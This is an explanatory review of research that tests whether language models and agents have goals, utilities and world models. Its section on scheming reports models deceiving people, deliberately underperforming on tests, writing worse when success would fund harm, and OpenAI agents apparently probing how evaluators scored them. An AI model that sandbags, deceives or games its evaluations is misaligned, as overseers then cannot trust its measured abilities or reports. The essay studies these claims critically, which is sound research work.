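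Zhou and Ackerman looked for the same effect in writing. They told seven models that they were in a competition and that, if their text won, the sponsor would fund some outcome, such as saving 1,000 people from a named country. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models judged which text was better without being shown which outcome had been offered.

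Zhou and Ackerman also changed the prompt in other ways to check that the models could write better or worse and that the judges would notice.

| Change to the prompt | Comparisons won by the changed version |
|---|---|
| A preferred outcome in place of a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
| A strong appeal for effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer in place of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome in place of none | 40.5% |

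The first figure is indistinguishable from chance, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so any average effect must be small. Offering outcomes that the models ranked further apart made no difference. The other three rows are evidence that the judges and the tasks do not explain this result.

A defender of utility maximization could say that the models care far more about helping the user than about the prize. Slama and colleagues similarly speculate that training for helpfulness drowns out other preferences. But models that improved when urged to try harder can't have been doing their best already, which counts against this defence. Another defence is that the models didn't believe the sponsor was real. Harmful outcomes did change their work, so they don't ignore stated consequences altogether. But developers probably trained them to avoid helping with such causes whether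 or not the story is true. A researcher could test this second defence by making the consequences more credible.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in games involving money, a partner and the environment. It predicts the models' choices in the final round of each game from preferences fitted only to their answers to direct questions. Nothing follows the final round, so a lack of foresight can't explain a wrong prediction. The most consistent discrepancy was in how much money the models earned for themselves.

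Measuring a model's beliefs separately from its choices can make such tests stricter. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model for its probabilities as well as its decisions, then look for the costs that best explain the decisions. Suppose a model recommends treating a patient to whom it assigns a 20% chance of being ill. If it is minimizing expected cost, it must weight a missed illness at least four times as heavily as an unnecessary treatment, because 0.8/0.2 = 4. If it then advises against treating a similar patient with a 30% chance, the ratio can be at most 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. No fixed pair of costs fits both decisions, and the observer can't explain the conflict by assuming different beliefs, because the model has already stated its probabilities.

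### Able but unwilling

A model that fails at a task may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. The measures of goal-directedness that compare behaviour with success at a goal tend to mix the two up. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate them with the formula

goal-directedness = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀),

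where R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R* is the result it would get if it made full use of its abilities.

In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. It can measure each block any number of times, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%. Choosing blocks at random gives a tower of 15 centimetres on average. Suppose a model's measuring skill should let it average 16.8 centimetres, but it actually averages 16.2. It has gained 1.2 centimetres over random choice out of a possible 1.8, so its score is 0.67. Even a weak model scores 1 if it does as well as its skills allow.

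To estimate R*, Everitt and colleagues tested each skill separately. For this task, they asked the model only to estimate the height of one block, recorded its errors, and simulated how well it would choose blocks if it made errors of the same size. They did this for eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and added tasks that involved dividing blocks between two towers of similar height.

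Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building. One of its readings was 11.3 centimetres, though no block was taller than 10. GPT-4o built a specified arrangement almost perfectly when that was its only task, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan the arrangement. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped but did not close the gap.

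The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, and also when Everitt and colleagues checked how readily they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. If a model's score had depended mostly on the task, there would have been little reason to treat goal-directedness as a property of the model. There would also have been no reason to distinguish willingness from ability if all the models had scored 1.

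This is fairly good evidence that the score measures something stable, but it is less clear what. Developers may have trained some models to keep their answers short, and those models would also take few measurements in every task. The score also relies on the assumption that a model tries harder at small tasks than at large ones. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively, but they accept that accounting for ability could in theory fix some of their problem cases, such as the mouse that a black hole swallows whichever way it goes. The tests date from March and April 2025, and the models are much weaker than current ones, so the ranking is now mainly of historical interest.

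### Goals and maps in a grid world

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested GPT-OSS-20B's behaviour and examined its internals. They had the model navigate simulated mazes towards a goal square, with the whole maze in view, and compared each move with the best one available. The model chose worse moves in larger mazes and in those with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference. These changes probably would have affected a model that had merely learned to favour certain directions.

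In some mazes the model needed a key to open a door, and it reached the goal every time. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of attempts, but it picked up the key in 17%, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. The hypothesis that the model wants to reach the goal square therefore predicts nearly all its moves, and the hypothesis that it is drawn to keys predicts many of the exceptions. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress from games described in its training text.

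A move that is wrong in the real maze might still be sensible in the maze as the model represents it. To test this, researchers trained a small neural network to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The network labelled about 70% of squares correctly and usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one.

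This suggests that many errors come from a blurred map. But in an open maze, two of the four possible moves are often equally good, so a random move would often be right on a random map. The reconstructed maps also predicted the model's moves slightly less well overall than the real mazes did, at about 82% against 87%. Arghal and colleagues got better figures by allowing for up to ten likely positions of the model and the goal. However, a larger set of positions makes more moves count as correct, and Selten's measure would deduct points for that.

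They also trained networks to predict the model's next moves from its internal activity. Using activity from just before the model acted, the best network got the next move right 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The networks were better at predicting five moves in a row when they used activity from before the model had reasoned about the maze, succeeding 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. So the model's internal activity contains some information about a plan, but not much about its later steps.

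It is uncertain whether the model uses the map that the researchers can read from its internal activity. When they altered that activity at a single layer, in the places where they had read the map, the model's moves didn't change. Its moves changed only when they altered every layer at once, either where the model processes the maze or immediately before it acts. If the map were a belief that guides action, changing it should change what the model does, and nobody has yet shown this for this model.

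### Do failures look like the pursuit of a wrong goal?

Many worries about AI concern systems that competently pursue goals nobody intended. An AI system might instead fail by doing things that serve no goal. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) compares the two possibilities by running a model on the same task many times and splitting its errors into bias, which is the same on every run, and variance, which differs between runs.

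Hägele and colleagues call the share of a model's error that is due to variance *error-incoherence*. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has an average squared error of 16, all from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has the same average squared error, but its average answer is correct, so the error is all from variance and its error-incoherence is 1. A model that answers 10 half the time and 14 the other half has an average squared error of 8, with 4 from bias and 4 from variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.5.

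On every task and advanced model tested, error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, rose the longer the model spent reasoning and acting. If long reasoning mostly helped models pursue wrong goals more consistently, that share should have fallen, so the result counts against that prediction for these models and tasks. Larger models were more coherent in some experiments but not in others.

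This is weaker evidence against wrong goals in general, because an agent can have a constant goal and erratic results, like a burglar who tries a different house each night and sometimes gets in. Error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, can also rise without any fall in bias, the consistent part of the error. If the bias part stays at 4 while the variance part grows from 4 to 12, error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.75. A low score doesn't establish a goal either, since a clock that is always ten minutes fast is wrong in the same way every time but has no goal.

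### The dispute over scheming

Scheming is the covert pursuit of goals that an AI system's developers or users did not intend. Researchers have published examples of models that seem to do this, including some that deceive people or deliberately do badly on tests (sandbagging). In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compare this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argue that researchers in both fields relied too much on anecdotes, attributed human traits to their subjects too readily, and lacked proper controls and a clear theory of what they were testing.

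The comparison is apt because a control changed the conclusion about at least one ape. Herbert Terrace, who had led a project to teach sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim, studied the video recordings and found that many of Nim's signs copied ones his teachers had just made. Similarly, a model may appear to scheme because the researchers' prompt told it to or strongly hinted that it should. Slama and colleagues, including Summerfield, object that researchers in earlier experiments usually told models how to act, which makes it hard to separate a model's own preferences from its ability to follow instructions. They tried to avoid this problem in their donation study by using prompts that didn't ask the models to act on their preferences. They also note that monitoring by the UK's AI Security Institute, where they work, had not detected unprompted sandbagging.

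Anecdotes still have some value. One well-documented case is enough to refute the claim that a model never deceives anyone, and safety researchers have good reason to care about rare but dangerous behaviour. But researchers need controls to show how common the behaviour is and what causes it. For example, Zhou and Ackerman's models wrote worse when success would fund something harmful than they did with a neutral prompt. That comparison is better evidence of unprompted underperformance than a single transcript would be. It isn't evidence of scheming, because training a model to avoid harmful requests could have the same effect without any hidden plan.

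Even when a system is clearly pursuing a goal, investigators have to compare rival explanations of what that goal is. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, did this in August 2026 when it investigated a group of OpenAI agents. It judged that their main motive was probably to learn how the evaluators scored them, rather than to steal the answers. Agents with these two motives would look for different information, so evidence can favour one explanation over the other, whereas the claim that the agents were "misaligned" fits both.

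### Which theories the results bear on

For large models facing simple questions, the pairwise choices mostly support the modest form of utility maximization, in which utilities only summarize choices. A bolder form, in which the same utilities guide everything a model does, has mostly failed so far in the experiments on writing and test performance. Its defenders could limit it to choices and advice, but they would then lose their reason for expecting fitted utilities to predict dangerous behaviour.

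The block and maze experiments bear on goal ascription because they compare what a model does with what it would do if it were pursuing a stated goal. In both, the researchers assigned the goal in the prompt. Success therefore shows that ascribing this goal is useful, but it is little evidence about whether a model has goals that nobody gave it. The split between bias and variance is only indirect evidence on that question. Uncontrolled anecdotes of scheming are barely evidence for or against either theory, since a model that follows hints would produce them too.

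None of these experiments tests the free energy principle or active inference. The block task comes closest to testing active inference. An active inference agent would value extra measurements for the information as well as for the taller tower, but the models took too few. A modeller could still explain this result by giving the agent overconfident beliefs about its first measurements. The task would test active inference only if the modeller fixed those beliefs in advance, perhaps by asking the models how accurate they think one measurement is.

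## What would a theory of AI agency need in order to be testable?

In the clearest experiments on language models, the researchers decided beforehand what counted as the agent, which goals to consider and what to compare them with. A theory of AI agency can't fail a test until someone has made these decisions. Suppose an AI system steers a robot through an office building with 1,000 rooms. The robot turns left or right at each junction, and an observer suspects that it is trying to reach the charging room.

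### What counts as the agent

The observer first has to say which system has the goal. An AI agent usually consists of a language model, some instructions, a set of tools and often a file of notes that the model can reread. If the model remembers nothing between sessions but its notes preserve a plan, the model alone pursues nothing for longer than a session, while the model and its notes together may pursue the plan for weeks. Either choice of system is reasonable, but an observer who chooses after seeing the behavior can explain persistence by including the notes and forgetfulness by leaving them out.

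The choice of variables and time scale matters in the same way. A robot that wanders all day but always spends the night in the charging room looks aimless if we record its turns, but purposeful if we record its location each midnight.

Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, makes a theory's scope part of its score. Each theory has to specify in advance the situations it covers, as prospect theory does by including both gains and losses. A wider scope improves a theory's accuracy score only where the theory predicts better than a baseline. A theory of agency could similarly include software agents and exclude chatbots, but correct predictions about chatbots would then not improve its score.

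### A limited list of goals and beliefs

Since every system fits some combination of goals and beliefs, the theory also has to limit which combinations it allows. For the robot, it could allow 1,000 goals, one for reaching each room, but it must not allow the goal of making exactly the turns the robot made.

The observer also needs to limit which beliefs they attribute to the robot. Otherwise, if the robot turns away from the charging room, a defender of the hypothesis can say that the robot believes the room is somewhere else. The observer could accept this explanation only when the robot's map or messages contain the mistake, because anyone can check those records.

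### Twenty turns

Suppose the observer names the charging room before the robot sets off. Her hypothesis gives each turn towards that room a probability of 0.8, and her baseline model, a coin toss, gives it 0.5. Each turn that fits adds ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.470 nats to the hypothesis's lead over the baseline, and each turn that doesn't fit subtracts ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.916. If all 20 turns fit, the lead is 20 × 0.470 = 9.4 nats, or odds of about 12,000 to 1. If 16 fit, it is 16 × 0.470 − 4 × 0.916 = 3.9 nats, or about 47 to 1.

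Now suppose she watches first and then picks whichever of the 1,000 rooms fits best. If each room had a prior probability of 1/1,000, she has to subtract ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats.

| Turns that fit | Lead if she named the room beforehand | Lead if she chose it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.4 | 2.5 |
| 19 | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| 18 | 6.6 | −0.3 |
| 16 | 3.9 | −3.1 |
| 13 | −0.3 | −7.2 |

The hypothesis survives this penalty if all 20 turns fit but not if only 16 do. The penalty guards against seeing a goal in random turns. If a robot turned at random, there would be only a 0.6% chance that at least 16 of its 20 turns fitted a given room. But if the directions to the 1,000 rooms were unrelated, the chance that at least one room fitted that well would be over 99%. The observer can avoid the penalty by using these 20 turns only to choose a room and then testing her choice on 20 new ones.

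A coin toss is also too weak a baseline. If the charging room was always to the right, like the mouse's cheese, a habit of turning right 80% of the time would explain the turns as well as the goal does. To tell the two apart, the observer can move the room, update the robot's map, and choose a route on which the room lies to the left at 10 of the next 20 junctions. If the robot turns towards the room every time, the log-likelihood of its turns is 10 × ln(0.8/0.2) = 13.9 nats higher under the goal than under the habit.

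Arghal and colleagues made a change of this kind in their mazes. They gave a language model two equally short routes to the goal square and put a useless key on one of them. A model whose only aim was to reach the goal would have no reason to prefer that route, but this one picked up the key in 67% of its attempts. It reached the goal 71% of the time, compared with 76% in matching mazes without a key.

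Finally, the observer has to say what result would count as failure. She might announce that 16 or more fitting turns out of 20 will support the hypothesis, 13 or fewer will refute it, and 14 or 15 will be inconclusive. A robot that turned at random would fail this test 94% of the time. A robot that headed for the charging room with probability 0.8 would pass only 63% of the time and fail 9% of the time, so 20 turns is a rather short test. With 40 turns and the same required strength of evidence, that robot would pass about 91% of the time.

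### How much could the theory have fitted?

Many theories have adjustable parameters and make predictions that are only approximately right. Selten's measure works poorly for these theories because it counts only the outcomes that a theory allows exactly. A formula with three parameters can exactly match almost none of the possible lists of 25 numbers, so it looks as strict as possible by this measure, even if it can come close to every list. Economists have developed two other measures for such cases.

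*Restrictiveness* is how badly a theory fits made-up data. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, generated random data sets that satisfied only a few basic assumptions, such as that people prefer more money to less. They fitted the theory to each data set and divided its error by the error of a naive rule. Restrictiveness is the average of these ratios. A theory that fits every data set perfectly scores 0, and one that usually does no better than the naive rule scores close to 1.

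*Completeness* is the share of the predictable variation in real data that a theory captures. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, define it as

(naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − lowest achievable error).

One can estimate the lowest achievable error with a table that lists the best prediction for each situation, based on many earlier observations of it. This separates a theory's mistakes from unpredictable noise. The best model tested of how people imitate random sequences was only 24% complete, so it missed most of what was predictable.

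Fudenberg, Gao and Liang applied both measures to the sure sums of money that people considered as good as each of 25 gambles. The naive rule, that people value a gamble at its average payout, had an error of 98.3. Prospect theory reduced that error by 34.5, to 63.8, and the table reduced it by 36.4, to 61.9. Prospect theory was therefore 34.5/36.4 = 95% complete.

| Theory | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
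|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory, three parameters | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| Prospect theory with only its two probability parameters | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Expected utility, one parameter | 0.18 | 0.81 |

Prospect theory's 95% is less impressive given its restrictiveness of 0.29, because it would also have fitted most made-up data fairly well. The two-parameter version is only slightly less accurate and rules out much more.

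We can do a similar calculation for the robot. If we choose its turns by coin toss, the best-fitting of the 1,000 rooms leaves only about 3 of the 20 turns wrongly predicted on average, compared with 10 for guessing. The hypothesis "it is heading for some room" therefore has a restrictiveness of about 0.3. Naming one room in advance raises this to about 1.

The observer could use completeness to check whether there is anything left to explain. If the robot turns towards the charging room 80% of the time and its errors are purely random, the goal hypothesis is 100% complete. If the robot nearly always goes wrong at glass doors, a table that included the doors might be wrong only 5% of the time. The goal hypothesis would then be (50 − 20)/(50 − 5) = 67% complete. Making such a table requires many observations of each situation, which are easy to get from a language model that answers single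 questions but hard to get from an agent that works on long projects that never repeat.

Einsiedler refines both measures, which normally score the best-fitting version of a theory. Researchers usually have some idea of a theory's parameters before they see new data, so Einsiedler took parameter values from earlier studies and used them, without refitting, to predict how people value gambles. Expected utility kept 85% of the completeness it had when fitted, and prospect theory kept 66%. Disappointment aversion, in which people give extra weight to results worse than they expected, kept 3%. The formulas themselves excluded little conceivable behaviour, and most of the content came from the earlier parameter values. Likewise, a theory that AI agents pursue goals with occasional errors would gain most of its content from specifying how often they err.

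The investigator's method can also add flexibility. *Could It Have Fit Anything?* (2026) measures the restrictiveness of procedures in which a language model chooses the formula. With made-up data, one procedure chose a standard economic formula 92% of the time, while a more flexible procedure chose it only 10% of the time. With real data, both chose it every time, so the final formula didn't show how flexible each procedure was. The same concern arises if researchers ask an AI system to read an agent's records and suggest what the agent wanted.

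### What competent agents must know

Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), in *General agents need world models*, take a different approach. They don't ask whether an agent has goals. They assign it goals and prove that if it is good enough at achieving them, its policy contains an accurate model of its environment. (A version of the paper with a fourth author has the title *General agents contain world models*.)

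The proof infers probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door that opens 30% of the time. A researcher gives it a task it can complete in two ways. It can turn left, push the door 100 times, and succeed if the door opens at most k times, or it can turn right, push the door 100 times, and succeed if the door opens more than k times. A competent robot turns right when k is 10 and left when k is 50. Its choice should switch when k is about 30, so the researcher can estimate how often the door opens without looking inside the robot or watching the door.

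The theorem covers environments with a finite number of states, at least two actions and fixed probabilities, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the current state and doesn't choose at random. A goal's depth, n, is the number of subgoals that the agent has to achieve in order. For every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If p is the true probability that an action leads to a given state, the estimate from the agent's choices is then wrong by at most

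√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With p = 0.3, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.068. The proof requires competence at only a small family of goals.

The guarantee is weak for rare events. If p = 0.01 and n = 101, the error bound is 0.014 even for a perfect agent. This is larger than p itself, so the agent may not need to know that the event can happen. Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing can be recovered from an agent that cares only about the result of its next action.

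No experiment could refute the theorem, but it has consequences for particular agents. If a robot's choices imply that the door opens 60% of the time, the robot will bet on more than 45 openings in 100 pushes, even though the actual chance of that many is less than one in a thousand. It must therefore fail at some of the tasks. But that conclusion follows almost directly from how the researcher obtained the estimate. A more informative test would use the recovered probabilities to predict what the robot does in a different kind of task, and compare those predictions with a baseline that assumes separate habits for each task.

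The theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. *Math for AI safety* (2026) similarly points out that an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt doesn't establish whether or how the agent represents the model. Richens and colleagues do avoid the problem of inferring both goals and beliefs from behaviour, because the researcher sets the goals.

They contrast their result with theorems that fit beliefs and utilities to an agent's choices. Beliefs and utilities can be fitted even to an agent that acts purely at random, whose choices tell us nothing about its surroundings. Their own theorem rules out an agent that might have seemed possible, one that is widely competent at long tasks but whose policy carries no information about how the world works.

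### Extensions and tests

Real agents rarely meet the theorem's conditions. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee. The recovered model's average error was still low, and it fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, proved that such failures are unavoidable for a large class of agents. If an agent's choices are less than optimal and depend only on its goal and current state, it will fall below any fixed standard of competence once the goals are deep enough. They propose checking an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. In a simulated maze, an agent succeeded at a task when the key and door it needed were at places that had passed the check, but it often got stuck in loops when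 they were at places that had failed. However, the check compares the agent's choices with the true probabilities, so the places that pass are bound to have fairly accurate estimates. The researchers had also given the agent an explicit model to plan with, so finding a model was no surprise.

Lu and colleagues also show that, without such a check, an observer can take an agent that does badly at a set of goals and construct a different world in which the same behaviour would have done well. She can then say that the agent is competent in the world it believes in. This would be a redescription, because she could say it of any failure.

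*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act at random or see only part of their environment. For random agents, δ must be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two ways of completing a task would reveal nothing. The result for partly hidden environments is odd because the goals refer to states the agent may be unable to see, so it can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. Cifuentes points out that if the goals concerned only what the agent observes, the agent might not need to know the underlying world.

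Two other papers, *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) and *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026), replace competence at every goal with competence on average, which is closer to what a benchmark measures. The second concerns agents built on language models. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that these theorems assume the agent already knows which task it faces. An agent that has to work this out from experience needs memory, so the paper examines what it must remember.

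The most striking test so far is in *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026). It studied agents that learn how much reward to expect from each action but never learn an explicit model of their surroundings. One agent had learned to move a simulated two-jointed arm to four positions. The researchers used its reward estimates to recover its implicit model of how the arm moves, then trained new policies entirely inside that model. These policies were nearly optimal at turning the joints at a chosen speed, although the original agent's rewards had depended only on position. The model could easily have been wrong about speed, so it was a risky prediction that policies trained in it would succeed.

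Among agents with networks of different sizes, those that earned more reward had more accurate recovered models (the rank correlation between reward and error was −0.98). Network size could have caused both the higher reward and the greater accuracy. In another environment, a car on a hill, the models recovered from two agents with different goals were 42 times closer to each other than to the truth. The agents may have made the same mistakes, or the recovery method may have introduced some of the error. The method also needs the agent's internal reward estimates, and Letcher and colleagues haven't tried it in very large environments.

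### Theories that aren't meant to be tested

Some theories of agency aim to define terms, and a definition can't be false. For example, mathematicians exclude 1 from the prime numbers by convention, because this makes theorems about factors simpler. McGregor and colleagues see their work partly this way. They ask what it means to treat a system *as if* it were an agent, and leave open whether real agency requires something more. They think it is worth being able to say in what sense even a thermostat behaves like an agent, and they consider it a strength that one system can have several acceptable interpretations.

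Other theories aim to guide design. Richens and colleagues argue that if capable agents can't avoid learning a model of the world, engineers lose a main reason for avoiding explicit models. Richens and colleagues also suggest that safety researchers could extract an agent's model and use it to check the agent's plans. Engineers can take this advice without asking whether the theorem is falsifiable.

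Theories of agency that make no empirical claims should still be judged by whether they are useful, which can also be tested. For example, two auditors who use the same definition of an agent should agree more often about which parts of a company's software are agents than two auditors who rely on their own judgement. If they don't, the definition hasn't helped with this task. If they do, it has helped, but their agreement isn't evidence that the software has goals.

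### Language models as active inference agents

In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) apply active inference to large language models. They argue that the models fit the theory except for lacking a tight feedback loop between acting in the world and perceiving the effects. They say that closing this loop might make models more self-aware and give them a drive to reduce their prediction errors by changing the world.

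The comparison describes language models but rules out little. The claim about closing the loop could be shown false, but only once it is more specific. Many language models now run commands and read the results, which closes the loop within a single task. It would close more fully if developers also kept training a model on records of its actions' results. A defender of the claim has to say which of these counts. Otherwise, she can answer any negative result by saying the loop isn't tight enough yet.

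She also has to predict which surroundings the model will prefer. A drive to reduce prediction errors would make it prefer predictable ones, but active inference agents also value information, which can lead them to prefer surroundings they don't yet understand. If either preference would confirm the theory, observing the model's preference can't test it.

Suppose a theorist predicts that a model trained on the effects of its own actions will prefer predictability. Researchers could train one copy of a model on the effects of its own actions and another on the same amount of data about a different model's actions. They could then have both copies choose between pairs of tasks, one with files that change unpredictably and one without. The tasks in each pair would need equal reward and difficulty, because a model that only pursued reward would also choose predictable files if they made the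 work easier. The prediction would fail if the first copy chose the stable files no more often than the second.
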